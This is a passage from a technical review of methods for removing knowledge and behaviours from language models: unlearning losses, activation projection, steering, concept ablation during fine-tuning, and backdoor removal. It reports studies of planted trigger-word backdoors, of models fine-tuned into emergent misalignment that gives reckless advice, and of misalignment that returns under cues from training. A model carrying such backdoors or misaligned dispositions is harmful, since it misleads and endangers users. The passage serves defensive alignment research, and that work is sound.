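$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\big[\log(1 + r^{\beta})\big]$$

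where $\beta$ is a positive setting that the developer chooses. Differentiating this loss gives the gradient ascent update for each example, multiplied by

$$\frac{2r^{\beta}}{1 + r^{\beta}}$$

At the start, $r = 1$ and the factor is 1, so NPO begins exactly like gradient ascent. With $\beta = 1$, the factor falls to 0.18 when an answer is ten times less probable than at the start, and to 0.02 when it is a hundred times less probable, so forgotten examples have little further effect on training. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the factor stays close to 1 and NPO approaches gradient ascent.

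Zhang and colleagues prove that NPO moves a model towards collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent does. It still moves the model towards collapse, because the factor that scales its gradient never reaches zero, so developers usually add a retain term to NPO too.

In the TOFU benchmark, a model is fine-tuned on biographies of 200 invented authors and must then forget some of them. Earlier methods struggled to forget even 10% of the data, while NPO with a retain term gave reasonable results even for 50%. Some researchers avoid TOFU because knowledge from fine-tuning may be easier to remove permanently than knowledge from pre-training. But TOFU is arguably the more relevant test for a developer who wants to remove something that fine-tuning introduced.

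### Representation misdirection

Gradient ascent and NPO act on the model's output. *Representation misdirection for unlearning* (RMU) acts on the activations of one layer, usually an early one. Tian and Zhou, in *A Robust Unlearning Method with Adaptive Knowledge Guidance and Memory Preservation*, give its loss as

$$L_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\,\lVert h - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\,\lVert h - h_0 \rVert^2$$

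with both terms averaged over tokens. Here $h$ is the activation in the model being trained, $h_0$ is the activation in a frozen copy of the original, $u$ is a random unit vector, and $c$ and $\alpha$ are settings. The first term drives activations on the forget set towards a large multiple of $u$, which later layers can't use to answer the question. The second holds activations on the retain set in place. Unlike the gradient ascent term, the first term has a minimum, which the model reaches when its activations arrive at the target.

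The developer must draw the random vector $u$ once and use it at every training step. Dang and colleagues used a variant that adds the vector to the original activation, so the target is $h_0 + c\,u$. With a fixed $u$, Zephyr's accuracy on WMDP fell from 54.4% to 26.5%. With a new $u$ at every step, it fell only to 53.1%, because random vectors average out to zero and the best compromise between all the targets is the original activation.

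In their main comparison, a fixed random target gave these results:

| Model | WMDP before | WMDP after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 54.4% | 25.6% | 58.4% | 55.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 55.7% | 25.5% | 59.6% | 53.6% |

Dang and colleagues acknowledge that this may only mask the knowledge, since the training redirects activations and need not erase anything from the weights.

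### The retain set and the knowledge it leaves out

A retain term penalises changes only on texts in the retain set. Anything outside both sets is protected only to the extent that it uses the same internal representations as the retain set. Knowledge close to the forget set is most at risk because it shares more representations with the forget set than most retained text does.

Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, computed the weight update for unlearning "The capital of France is Paris" in a small Llama model. They used its similarity to other updates to estimate how much it would disrupt other facts. By this estimate, the update would weaken a related English fact, that Madrid is the capital of Spain, 84% as much as the target, but would weaken the Paris fact only 16% as much in Russian and 4% as much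 in Portuguese.

Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, tested whether shared representations cause unlearning to damage other capabilities. They trained six small language models on Wikipedia and varied how much the models' representations of biology overlapped with those of other subjects. For part of the training, biology articles could update only one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP units in each layer. The model also processed a tenth of the other articles with these components switched off. The longer this phase lasted, the further apart the activations for biology and other subjects became.

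The researchers then unlearned biology from all six models and compared the damage at the same level of forgetting. With both weighted gradient ascent and RMU, the loss on retained subjects rose about four times as much in the most entangled model as in the least entangled ones. With a third method, which trains on the retain set while pushing the weights as far as possible from their original values, the ratio was 1.3 and the error ranges overlapped.

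Unlearning damaged medicine, chemistry and earth science, which were in neither the forget set nor the retain set, more than it damaged the retained subjects. Under gradient ascent, this damage was again about four times as large in the most entangled model. Under RMU, it was too small to show a clear order. The special training phase may have changed the models in other ways, but since the data and the unlearning methods stayed the same, this is the most direct evidence so far that entanglement causes collateral damage.

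Cheng, Chen and colleagues report in *A Mechanistic Perspective and Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* that the same procedure reliably erases some items in a forget set and leaves others in place. They attribute this partly to the internal pathways the model uses for each item. An average score over the forget set can therefore hide facts that the model still retains.

Sondej and Yang found that gradient ascent with a retain term often damaged predictions even on held-out text from the same source as the retain set. In one run with another method, the retain term eventually reversed the forgetting, probably because the forgetting and retain terms were changing the same representations.

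The best retain examples therefore lie close to the forget set. *RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) trains models to unlearn tendencies such as flattering the user, and pairs each bad answer with a good one to the same prompt or in the same context, so that the forget and retain terms conflict only over the behaviour. For the biography classifier, the equivalent would be pairs of biographies that differ only in gender.

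### Training only the responsible components

A developer can also protect other knowledge by restricting which weights training may change, instead of using examples. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2025) compared ways of choosing those weights to unlearn facts such as which sport an athlete plays, using three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters.

Common methods trace the output. They corrupt or restore one component at a time and select those that most affect the final answer. These tend to be the components that extract a fact near the end of the computation, so the fact can survive earlier in the model, where a differently worded question may still reach it. Guo and colleagues looked for the place where the model retrieves the fact:

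1. Train linear probes at each layer to predict the athlete's sport from the activations.
2. Find the layers over which the probes' accuracy rises quickly. The MLPs in these layers are adding the fact to the residual stream.
3. Train only these MLPs, with one loss term that favours a wrong sport for the chosen athletes, one that preserves the other athletes' sports, and one that preserves predictions on general text.

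Probes like these need a few fixed categories, so the researchers instead searched for MLPs that feed the extracting components when they studied a more varied set of facts.

Guo and colleagues report that training the lookup layers had fewer side effects and removed facts more thoroughly, including when they rephrased the prompts as multiple-choice questions. Training the parts of the model identified by output tracing often worked no better than training the whole model, so a developer who localises the wrong step can gain nothing from the extra work. The method also assumes that the model retrieves the unwanted factor at an identifiable point, which is plausible for an athlete's sport but much less so for a character trait.

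### Removing shared components from the update

*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations* (CIR) changes the update itself. For a single token, the update to a weight matrix has the form $g\,a^{\top}$, where $a$ is the activation entering the matrix and $g$ is the gradient at its output. On another input with activation $a'$, this update changes the output by

$$g\,(a \cdot a')$$

The side effect therefore depends on how much the two activations overlap. Suppose the activation for France's capital is $a = (3, 1, 0)$ and the one for Spain's is $a' = (3, 0, 1)$. The first coordinate stands for what the sentences share, such as the idea of a capital city. Since $a \cdot a = 10$ and $a \cdot a' = 9$, the update changes the output for Spain 90% as much as it does for France.

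CIR deletes the shared part of $a$ before computing the update. Replacing $a$ with $(0, 1, 0)$ gives an effect of 1 on France and 0 on Spain. The update must be ten times as large to achieve the same forgetting, but it no longer changes the neighbouring fact about Spain.

Sondej and Yang identify the shared part by how often it appears. They compute the mean and top principal components of the activations across the forget set, do the same for the gradients, and project these out. They remove 24 components from the activations and 36 from the gradients, recomputing them after each pass through the data. They apply the projection only to the update, so the model can still use these directions.

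Sondej and Yang tested CIR on hazardous biology and cybersecurity facts in Llama 3.1 8B, stopping training once the loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1%. At that limit, neither gradient ascent with a retain term nor Circuit Breakers, another method that disrupts activations, lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. They then allowed these two methods a 3% rise. After an attempt to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning, CIR had still lowered accuracy 80 times as much as they had on biology and 30 times as much on cybersecurity.

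CIR assumes that common representations are irrelevant to what the model should forget. Sondej and Yang say this holds for rare facts but often fails for tendencies such as deceptiveness, whose representations occur in many kinds of text. Their later method, RepSelect, makes two changes that help with tendencies. It trains a temporary LoRA adapter on the bad examples so that the tendency is active when it computes the update, then discards the adapter. It also weakens the strongest components in proportion to their strength instead of deleting them. Without the adapter, RepSelect lost 14 to 66% of its effect on two tendencies and on facts about real people.

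Sondej and colleagues compared RepSelect with standard methods at equal damage, stopping each one when its KL divergence from the original on Wikipedia text reached 0.01. The prompts in this test contained five examples of the unwanted answers, which makes a model more likely to give them:

| Method (Llama 3.1 8B) | Accuracy on hazardous biology | Probability of answers encouraging animal abuse |
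|---|---|---|
| None | 51.7% | 20.0% |
| Gradient ascent with retain term | 39.4% | 2.0% |
| NPO | 51.1% | 14.5% |
| RMU | 29.4% | 17.8% |
| RepSelect | 0.1% | 1.3% |

RepSelect also kept MMLU accuracy within 1 to 2% of the original. NPO hardly works here because the damage limit is strict. RMU removes more when the developer tolerates more damage. Gradient ascent came close to RepSelect on animal abuse but not on biology, so the advantage of a precise update is much clearer for knowledge than for this tendency.

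A further refinement uses the same mathematics as LEACE. Suppose an update changes the output in proportion to the dot product of its input with a vector $b$. Among all choices of $b$ with the same effect on the forget-set activation $a$, the one that changes the output least on retained text is proportional to $S^{-1}a$, where $S$ is the covariance matrix of the retained activations (assuming they average zero). This choice gives little weight to directions along which the retained activations vary a lot. Sondej and colleagues now recommend a version of RepSelect that approximates this choice, because it did better in follow-up tests.

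### Switching off autoencoder latents

Sparse autoencoders allow a developer to target part of the text without changing the weights. The developer picks latents that are often active on the forget set and rarely active on the retain set, and subtracts their contributions while the model runs:

$$x' = x - \sum_{j \in F} f_j\,d_j$$

Here $F$ is the set of chosen latents. On text where none of them is active, every $f_j$ is zero and the activation doesn't change. Projecting out the same directions would still change it, since other latents with overlapping directions contribute to the activation along them.

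The edit is only as selective as the latents it targets. If a chosen latent is also active on harmless biology, the edit will damage the model's performance there, and any hazardous knowledge that the chosen latents don't carry will remain available. Suppressing one latent can also work much better on one behaviour than on another, as it did with the sentiment and refusal backdoors. A single latent can also control several behaviours.

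### Side behaviours from the target vector

RMU's random target looks like a neutral choice. Dang and colleagues replaced it with vectors for particular concepts, which they found with linear probes, and unlearned the same hazardous knowledge. The models forgot about as much as before, but their behaviour on unrelated tasks changed in line with the concept. In Zephyr, the results were:

| Concept used as target | What the test measures | Original | Random target | Concept target |
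|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Correct answers on TruthfulQA | 39.0% | 38.4% | 44.9% |
| Positive sentiment | Negative reviews labelled negative | 82.5% | 77.1% | 43.9% |
| Naming capitals | Capitals named when given only a country | 24.6% | 11.2% | 69.0% |

Training models to remove the truthfulness component from activations on hazardous text had the opposite effect from training them to add to it. Zephyr's TruthfulQA score fell to 26.1%.

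None of these tests involved hazardous biology or cybersecurity, so the shift the models learned for the forget set must also affect other inputs. It probably spread because the retain set was Wikipedia text, which contains few film reviews or bare prompts for capital cities. A random vector may spread in the same way without producing a recognisable behaviour. One Mistral model trained with a random target gave neither of the two possible labels to 93.2% of positive reviews, while the original model labelled all of them. The trained model's MMLU score had fallen by only 8.3 points, too little to suggest a failure on that scale.

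The effects on other tasks are also larger than Dang and colleagues suggest. They describe unrelated tasks as unaffected when the target is the vector for one task, such as giving antonyms. But when the target was the vector for any of the three other tasks they tried, Zephyr's accuracy in naming capitals fell from 24.6% to between 0.7% and 8.4%, lower than the 11.2% it scored with a random target.

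A developer might choose a target with welcome side effects, but a large gain in one capability can come with a loss in others. Training with a vector for the effect of seeing five worked examples raised Qwen2.5 7B's score on a mathematics test without examples from 10.1% to 47.2%, but lowered its MMLU score from 71.8% to 58.7%.

### Misalignment caused by unlearning

Unlearning can also make a model less safe in domains well outside the forget set. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (Mushtaq, Ramakrishna et al., 2025) found that unlearning safe behaviour in one narrow domain weakened it in unrelated domains, and that adding retain data from those domains only partly restored it. MMLU scores barely changed, partly because the researchers had selected checkpoints that preserved them, so a developer who checks only general knowledge could miss this damage. The retain set should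 therefore include examples of safe behaviour from many domains, even when the unlearning target has nothing to do with safety.

### Unlearning backdoors

Overwriting, a defence that Kim and colleagues compared with NEEDLE, trains a model to ignore a known trigger. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) asked in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* whether this training also removes backdoors that the developer doesn't know about.

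They planted eight backdoors in models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, each triggered by a sequence of three unusual words. Two backdoors switched the output to French or German, two made its tone positive or negative, two changed it to capitals or lower case, and two produced a fixed sentence. For each backdoor, the researchers then trained a separate copy of the model for 20 steps on web text, with that backdoor's trigger inserted into 1% of the samples.

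In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one. Training on the same kind of text without triggers didn't suppress it, so ordinary forgetting can't explain the result. The fixed-sentence backdoors mostly survived the removal of the others. After removal, scores on three standard benchmarks stayed within half a point of the backdoored model's or improved.

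The effect also appeared between backdoors planted at different stages of training. Gaperon, a third family of models, had acquired its French and German backdoors during pre-training. In the 8-billion-parameter version, removing either one removed the other, and removing a lower-case backdoor that had been planted later weakened both.

Bouger and colleagues explain these patterns by the similarity of the changes that each removal makes. For every attention head and MLP, they measured how far a removal had moved the activations on prompts with a given trigger. They then added up the differences between two removals:

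$$D = \sum_{\ell} \big|\, s_{\ell} - s_{\ell}^{\text{ref}} \,\big|$$

Here $s_\ell$ is the average shift in component $\ell$ after removing some other backdoor, and $s_\ell^{\text{ref}}$ is the shift after removing the backdoor in question. The backdoor worked less often when $D$ was smaller (average rank correlation 0.93 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.72 in the larger Gaperon model). Some of this correlation is expected because the data include the early steps of each run, when $D$ is large and the backdoor still works. $D$ also compares only the sizes of the shifts, so it could be small even if two removals move activations in different directions.

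A defender can't compute $D$ for an unknown backdoor, because doing so requires the trigger. Bouger and colleagues instead propose planting several known backdoors and then removing them, hoping this will also remove the attacker's. The main doubt is whether this works for other kinds of trigger, since the models may only have learned to ignore groups of three odd words. In one test, the researchers replaced the trigger of the positive-sentiment backdoor with ten owl emojis. Removing the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji backdoor, but removing the emoji backdoor noticeably weakened the French one. Transfer between these two backdoors had already been weak with ordinary triggers, so the test is inconclusive.

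## Removing emergent misalignment during training and after it

Developers can try to reduce emergent misalignment during training, by blocking or shifting chosen directions, or afterwards, by editing the finished model. Several edits to finished models removed only a third to a half of the misaligned answers. In one experiment, blocking a subspace during training removed all of them, but the model also stopped showing the narrow behaviour in its training data. In another, steering activations away from the unwanted direction during training doubled the misalignment.

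### Steering a finished model

Chen and colleagues introduced *persona vectors*, which are directions for character traits such as malice or flattery, in 2025. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), an automated procedure can find such a vector from only a plain-language description of the trait. It computes a difference in means and keeps the layer at which the vector changes behaviour most. To suppress the trait, the developer subtracts a constant multiple of the vector from the model's activations while it runs. Because the offset is constant, it also shifts harmless activations and can damage ordinary answers.

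Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, measured that damage in Llama 3.3 70B. They computed directions for honesty and compassion from 50 prompts each, using opposing system prompts and a linear probe. The probe directions were close to the differences in means (average cosines of 0.94 and 0.99). The researchers then compared a constant shift with two selective methods, which leave a token alone if its reading $\rho = v \cdot h$ is at or above the probe's threshold $m$. Below the threshold, the methods compute

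$$h' = h + (s - \rho)\,v \qquad \text{or} \qquad h' = h + 2\alpha(m - \rho)\,v$$

The left formula moves every such token to the same target $s$, while the right formula reflects the token across the threshold $m$ with strength $\alpha$. If $m = 1$, $s = 5$ and $\alpha = 1$, a token with a reading of −2 moves to 5 under the left formula and 4 under the right, so the effects are similar. A token with a reading of 0.9 moves to 5 under the left formula but only to 1.1 under the right.

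This difference matters because ordinary text in Llama often lies close to the honesty threshold or below it. The methods had these effects on MMLU accuracy:

| Method | Steering towards honesty | Steering towards compassion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.2% | 82.2% |
| Constant shift | about 69% | about 75% |
| Move to target | 65.8% | 78.3% |
| Reflect | 78.9% | 82.1% |

At higher strengths, the constant shift towards compassion pushed accuracy below 25%, the score expected from random guessing. None of the methods measurably slowed the model.

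To test steering on emergent misalignment, Herbster and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on risky financial advice, which raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. They then steered the fine-tuned model with the original model's honesty direction. The rate fell to 24.2% with the target method and 20.8% with reflection.

Steering made the model more honest than it had been before fine-tuning. On MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, fine-tuning had lowered the honesty score from 56.3% to 46.2%, and steering raised it to 79.4% and 74.6%. Yet at least a fifth of the steered model's answers were still misaligned. Dishonesty is probably only part of the unwanted factor, since a model can sincerely recommend something harmful. The experiment also did not test a random direction as a control, so general disruption may account for some of the improvement.

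### Projecting a direction out of a finished model

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5 32B on bad medical advice and took the difference in means between the resulting model's misaligned and aligned answers. Projecting out this direction in the most effective band of layers lowered misalignment from 21.4% to 9.8%, while projecting out a random direction left it near 22%. Projecting it out at every layer lowered misalignment to 3.1% but made more of the answers incoherent.

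They also built a persona vector from the original instruction-tuned model, following Chen and colleagues' procedure. Adding this vector misaligned all three models they tried, but removing it from the medical-advice model did not help. Misalignment was 27.3% after this edit, compared with 10.1% when they removed the model's own direction in the same run. The comparison is a little unfair because the persona vector had its largest effect at the last layer, where an edit can no longer influence much computation. Still, removing a vector that can produce misalignment evidently does not always cure it.

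Nadaf projected the persona subspace out of a misaligned model at generation time. Misalignment fell from 27.9% to 17.7%, a reduction of 36% (95% interval 17 to 52%). A random subspace left it at 28.2%. Together with the earlier result from Soligo and colleagues, in the first row, the edits compare as follows:

| Model | Where the direction came from | Layers edited | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
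| Qwen 14B | The misaligned model | All | 17% | 0.25% |
| Qwen 32B | The misaligned model | One band | 21.4% | 9.8% |
| Qwen 32B | The misaligned model | All | 21.4% | 3.1% |
| Qwen 14B | The original model (reckless speakers) | Three | 27.9% | 17.7% |
| Llama 70B | The original model (honesty) | One | 40.7% | 20.8–24.2% |

Edits using directions from the misaligned model removed more misalignment than edits using directions from the original model. But the edits in the upper rows also covered more layers, and the last row used steering instead of projection, so the origin of the direction may not be the main reason for the difference.

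Nadaf offers two explanations for the two thirds that remained. Misalignment may reach the output by other routes, or the edit may be weaker at generation time than during training. A further test fits the first explanation. Nadaf projected out the persona subspace from a model whose misalignment came from a single steering direction, and the model gave no misaligned answers in 2,800 attempts.

### Why three weight edits failed

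Nadaf also tried to remove the misalignment permanently, with three edits to the weights:

1. **Separating the disposition from a skill.** Nadaf tried to remove the general tendency to behave badly while keeping the ability to depict a bad character on request. The ability fell at least as much as the tendency.
2. **Subtracting part of the fine-tuning.** In three misaligned models, Nadaf subtracted the part of the weight change that lay along the persona subspace. Misalignment did not fall.
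3. **Weight orthogonalisation.** Nadaf projected the persona subspace out of output matrices, then added the persona direction to the activations in increasing doses. Misalignment appeared at the same dose as in the unedited model. When Nadaf extracted the persona subspace again from the edited model, about 97% of it lay inside the subspace that the edit was meant to clear.

The subtraction was unlikely to work because it removed only 0.3% of the total weight change.

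The 97% figure means that the edited model's activations still varied along the cleared directions. Some part of the model must therefore still have been writing to those directions, as happens when orthogonalisation leaves some matrices unedited.

All three edits also assume that fine-tuning changes the weights along the same directions in which the misalignment shows up in the activations, which may not be true. Suppose that fine-tuning makes an early layer write along $b$, and that a later layer, with its original weights, responds to $b$ by writing along the persona direction $d$. The activations then move along $d$, although the weight change has no component along $d$. Subtracting that component therefore removes nothing, and the early layer still writes along $b$.

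The measurements are consistent with this explanation. Nadaf reports that the directions used in the edits overlapped with the misalignment direction about as much as chance would predict. The weight changes in the misaligned models were concentrated roughly a hundredfold in a different, eight-dimensional subspace, which Nadaf calls the *write core*. Nadaf never edited the write core after training, so the best-targeted weight edit remains untested.

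A related experiment suggests that this edit might also damage other capabilities. Nadaf prevented a fine-tuning run from writing into the write core and measured the model's preference for misaligned over aligned answers as a difference in log-probability. The preference fell by 0.54, compared with 0.15 when the run avoided a random subspace of the same size. The rate of misaligned answers fell only from 22.6% to 20.9%. The corresponding score for depicting a bad character on request dropped from 9.31 to 3.50, but was 9.56 with the random restriction.

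The three failures are limited evidence against weight editing, because the edits all used the same kind of direction and Nadaf judged them by log-probabilities, without scoring free-form answers from the edited models.

### Concept ablation fine-tuning

*Concept ablation fine-tuning* (CAFT) blocks unwanted concepts while the model learns. kh4dien and colleagues apply it in three steps:

1. Choose directions for unwanted concepts by hand, from the principal components of the change in activations or from autoencoder latents.
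2. Fine-tune the original model on the same data, projecting the chosen subspace out of its activations throughout. Because the projection is part of the model's computation, it also removes the corresponding part of the gradients that pass back through it.
3. Take the projection away and use the model normally.

A developer who uses principal components has to fine-tune twice, because the first run supplies the directions to block in the second. The training data can stay the same, which helps if nobody knows which examples to change.

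On insecure code, this version reduced misaligned answers 18-fold in Qwen2.5-Coder 32B and 6-fold in Mistral Small 24B, though the researchers' summary gives a round figure of tenfold. The models still learned to write insecure code. Training on fewer examples also reduces misalignment, but at the same level of code vulnerability, CAFT models were much less misaligned than models trained on fewer examples.

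The other two tasks contained a shortcut that worked on every training example and failed on every test example. In one, the model had to choose the grammatically correct pronoun, but in the training sentences the pronoun's gender always matched a stereotype about a profession. In the other, each prompt contained two multiple-choice questions on different topics, and the model had to learn to ignore one of them. With ordinary fine-tuning, models learned the wrong rule on the pronoun task and in most versions of the two-question task. CAFT raised accuracy from near 0% to near 100% in some cases. Autoencoder latents worked better than principal components on these tasks but worse on emergent misalignment, so a developer can't choose between them in advance with much confidence.

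CAFT prevents a model from using certain concepts, but it doesn't determine what the model learns instead. The model might get around an incomplete projection or learn a different unwanted rule that nobody thought to block. kh4dien and colleagues expect training on examples of good behaviour to work better than CAFT against emergent misalignment when such examples are available.

### Blocking the persona subspace throughout training

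Nadaf used nearly the same operation to block the persona subspace. Since this subspace comes from the original model, a developer could block it in the first training run. In the main experiment, Nadaf trained LoRA adapters for Qwen2.5 14B on risky financial advice while projecting out four directions at each of three layers. Nadaf switched the projection off before testing, so the results reflect what the weights had learned.

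Nadaf also tested whether it is enough to restrict the weight updates. In these runs, which trained only the output matrices, the activations stayed intact and a filter removed part of each gradient. The table shows misaligned answers to general questions and the share of bad advice in answers to financial questions:

| Fine-tuning run | Misaligned answers | Bad financial advice |
|---|---|---|
| No projection | 27.7% | 0.902 |
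| Persona subspace removed from activations | 0.0% | 0.000 |
| Random subspace removed from activations | 27.5% | 0.894 |
| Output matrices only, no filter | 26.7% | 0.801 |
| Output matrices only, persona part of gradient removed | 26.6% | 0.819 |
| Output matrices only, persona part of gradient kept and the rest removed | 11.5% | 0.507 |

The first three rows each combine three training runs and 2,100 answers. With the persona subspace removed, the model gave no misaligned answers in any of the 83 question groups, and its average coherence score rose from 85.9 to 96.3. A weaker or slower version of ordinary training would probably have left some misalignment on the worst questions.

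The result held after two changes to the experiment. After a second pass through the data, misalignment was 0.024% with the projection and 25.3% without it. When the training data covered extreme sports instead of finance, the projection reduced misalignment from 25.9% to zero. Nadaf contrasts the second-pass result with that of a 2026 method by Ustaomeroglu and Qu, which penalises misalignment latents without blocking them. With that method, misalignment returned during the second pass.

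Filtering the gradient made no difference, probably for the same reason that the weight edits failed. The filter stops the trained matrices from learning to write along the persona subspace, but later layers can still use any signal that reaches the subspace indirectly, so making the model more reckless still lowers the training error. Projecting the subspace out of the activations keeps later layers from receiving that component from the edited layers, so strengthening it in those layers can't lower the error.

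### Collateral damage or part of the same factor?

Before the experiment, Nadaf set a limit of five percentage points for the loss of the narrow behaviour, giving reckless financial advice. The actual loss was 90 points. The experiment uses this behaviour as a stand-in for whatever a company wants its fine-tuning to teach, so by that standard the method failed, even though a developer would welcome the loss of this particular behaviour.

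The projection may have removed the narrow behaviour because it and the broad behaviour are the same factor in different settings, in which case no edit could remove one and keep the other. Giving reckless advice about money is arguably one example of being a reckless adviser, and the subspace came from descriptions of reckless speakers. Alternatively, the projection may have removed the model's ability to represent bad characters, or perhaps characters in general. Such a model would also struggle to write a convincing villain or to recognise manipulation in a message.

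The measurement can't distinguish these explanations because both columns of the table depend on the same alignment score. An answer to a general question counts as misaligned if it is coherent and scores below 30 out of 100, while an answer to a financial question counts as bad advice if it scores below 50. Any edit that raises alignment scores everywhere will push both figures to zero, whatever it did inside the model.

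The control with harmless data has the same flaw. A model fine-tuned on good advice kept its narrow behaviour under the projection, scoring 1.000, but an edit that makes answers more aligned was unlikely to reduce it. The random subspace and the gradient filter preserved the bad advice, but they also left alignment unchanged. Settling the question would require asking the projected model to portray a bad character and scoring the portrayal separately from alignment. Nadaf ran neither that test nor a test of general capabilities on this model.

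CAFT provides some evidence that the loss is avoidable, because its models kept writing insecure code. That narrow behaviour is measured by the number of vulnerabilities, which does not depend on an alignment score. But writing a vulnerable function may depend much less on a bad character than giving reckless advice does, so the result may not carry over to reckless advice.

Nadaf, working alone, tested only one model, which has 14 billion parameters, and trained it only with LoRA. The random control used a single random subspace in three training runs. The experiments are strong evidence that blocking a subspace can prevent emergent misalignment, but a developer would need to repeat them before relying on the method for another model.

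### Preventative steering and its reverse

Chen and colleagues also proposed *preventative steering*, which adds the vector for a bad trait during fine-tuning and stops adding it afterwards. This sounds like the opposite of CAFT, but a simplified calculation shows why both can work. Suppose that the training error is lowest when later layers receive a reading of $c$ along the trait direction. If the developer adds $k$ to the reading, the weights need to supply only the rest:

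$$r = c - k$$

Once the developer stops adding the vector, the model is left with $r$. With $c = 5$ and $k = 5$, training does not push the weights to change along this direction. Projection also removes that push, but does so by making later layers receive zero along it, whatever the weights supply.

Subtracting the vector during training should then backfire. With $k = -5$, the weights have to supply 10 to reach the same result, and the model keeps that reading when the steering stops. Drake and Eberstadt found an effect of this kind when they steered full fine-tuning on bad medical advice away from the misalignment direction. The table gives averages over three training runs, except for the range in the last column:

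| Model | No steering | Steering away | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.2% | 49.7% | 15.5–19.4% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 19.2% | 28.4% | 12.0% |

In one run on the smaller model, misalignment rose from 24.0% to 51.2%. The calculation predicts this rise, but not the fall in misalignment with random directions.

Drake and Eberstadt conclude that removing the direction helps only with some kinds of training data. In their account, insecure code contains no explicit harmful intent, and a low-rank adapter strengthens the bad persona as a shortcut to learning to write it. Blocking the shortcut forces the model to learn the task separately from the persona. Bad medical advice is openly harmful, so the persona is part of what the model has to learn, and training compensates for any attempt to suppress it.

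Their results with insecure code support the first half of this account. They trained LoRA adapters for Qwen2.5 32B while projecting out the misalignment direction, and misalignment fell from 4.75% to 1.6%. When they projected out a random direction instead, it was 4.4%. The models wrote insecure code 8.0% of the time with the misalignment projection and 10.4% with the random one. Drake and Eberstadt describe the skill as retained, but they also report a rate of 27.8% for ordinary fine-tuning. If the figures are comparable, both projections reduced the narrow behaviour by more than half.

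The second half is harder to reconcile with Nadaf's results, since financial and sports advice are openly harmful too and projection eliminated the misalignment they caused. The simplest explanation is that training can compensate along a direction that is subtracted but not along one that is projected out. But Nadaf also trained LoRA adapters and removed four directions per layer, while Drake and Eberstadt changed all the weights and steered along one direction.

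The training method can greatly affect how much misalignment appears. In Drake and Eberstadt's own runs with insecure code, 3.4% of answers were misaligned after LoRA and 0.3% after full fine-tuning. Nadaf's projection may therefore not work equally well with full fine-tuning.

### Misalignment that returns in certain contexts

Most of these experiments tested models on general questions, which would have missed the misalignment in the model trained on fish recipes. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and harmless chat. With up to 90% insecure code in the mixture, at most 0.4% and 2.1% of the answers to standard questions were misaligned. The researchers then added an instruction to write each answer as a Python string:

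| Insecure code in the training data | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

Cutting the share of insecure code in the training data from 90% to 20% barely reduced GPT-4o's misalignment when the prompt contained a cue from training. On some questions, misalignment was even higher with a smaller share of insecure code.

The same problem affects *inoculation prompting*, which adds an instruction to the training prompts to make the bad behaviour acceptable, as the educational requests did for insecure code. In Drake and Eberstadt's experiments, inoculation looked like a better remedy than projection. Misalignment fell from 4.75% to zero (0 of 800 attempts in each of three training runs), and the share of coherent code rose from 65% to 87%.

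Their test used eight standard questions without the inoculation instruction. Dubiński and colleagues found that prompts resembling the instruction can bring the misalignment back, even if they are harmless or have the opposite meaning. The effect was weaker, but still present, when the model had written the training answers itself or when the answers included reasoning.

Dubiński and colleagues did not test steering or projection. Nadaf tried an inoculation-style prompt on the model with orthogonalised weights, and the model's preference for misaligned answers rose above Nadaf's threshold for a return of the behaviour. The financial questions provide a partial check of projection during training, because they are the questions most like the training data. The model gave no bad advice in 236 scored answers. That is somewhat reassuring, but a stricter test would put financial cues into unrelated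 questions, as Dubiński and colleagues did with code and fish.

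## How removal damages other capabilities, and how the damage is measured

Removing an unwanted factor can damage a model's other abilities. The deleted direction may overlap with wanted ones, or the estimate of it may contain unrelated content. Wanted and unwanted behaviour may depend on the same component. An edit can also disturb early layers whose output later layers depend on, or produce activations unlike any that occurred during training. Common benchmarks miss much of this damage.

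### Superposition

A model that represents more features than it has dimensions must give them overlapping directions, which is called *superposition*. This works because most features are absent from most text, so two overlapping features are rarely active together. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) describes research on toy models showing that nonlinear layers can also filter out interference between features, for example by discarding weak readings.

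Lack of space forces only a little overlap. If $N$ unit vectors share a space of $n$ dimensions, the average of their squared overlaps is at least

$$\frac{N - n}{n\,(N - 1)}$$

Deleting a feature's direction removes a share of each other feature's signal equal to the squared overlap between their directions. For three features in two dimensions, the squared overlap between pairs averages at least 0.25, which three directions 120° apart achieve. For 100,000 features in 4,096 dimensions, the minimum average is only 0.00023, so deleting one direction could remove as little as 0.023% of the other features' signal on average.

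Crowding alone therefore doesn't explain severe damage, which requires directions much closer together than chance would put them. Directions this close often belong to related concepts. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) reports that removing horses from an image generator can also degrade its images of donkeys and zebras. With one removal method, a score for how well neighbouring concepts survived was 31.96 after removing castles, which were weakly entangled with other concepts (0.27), but only 1.81 after removing dogs, which were strongly entangled (0.89). Damage also increased with the strength of the erasure.

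A threshold that filters out interference can also magnify the effect of removing part of a signal. If a later layer responds only to the amount by which a reading exceeds 0.7, a reading of 1 produces a response of 0.3. Removing a quarter of the signal lowers the reading to 0.75 and the response to 0.05, a reduction of 83%.
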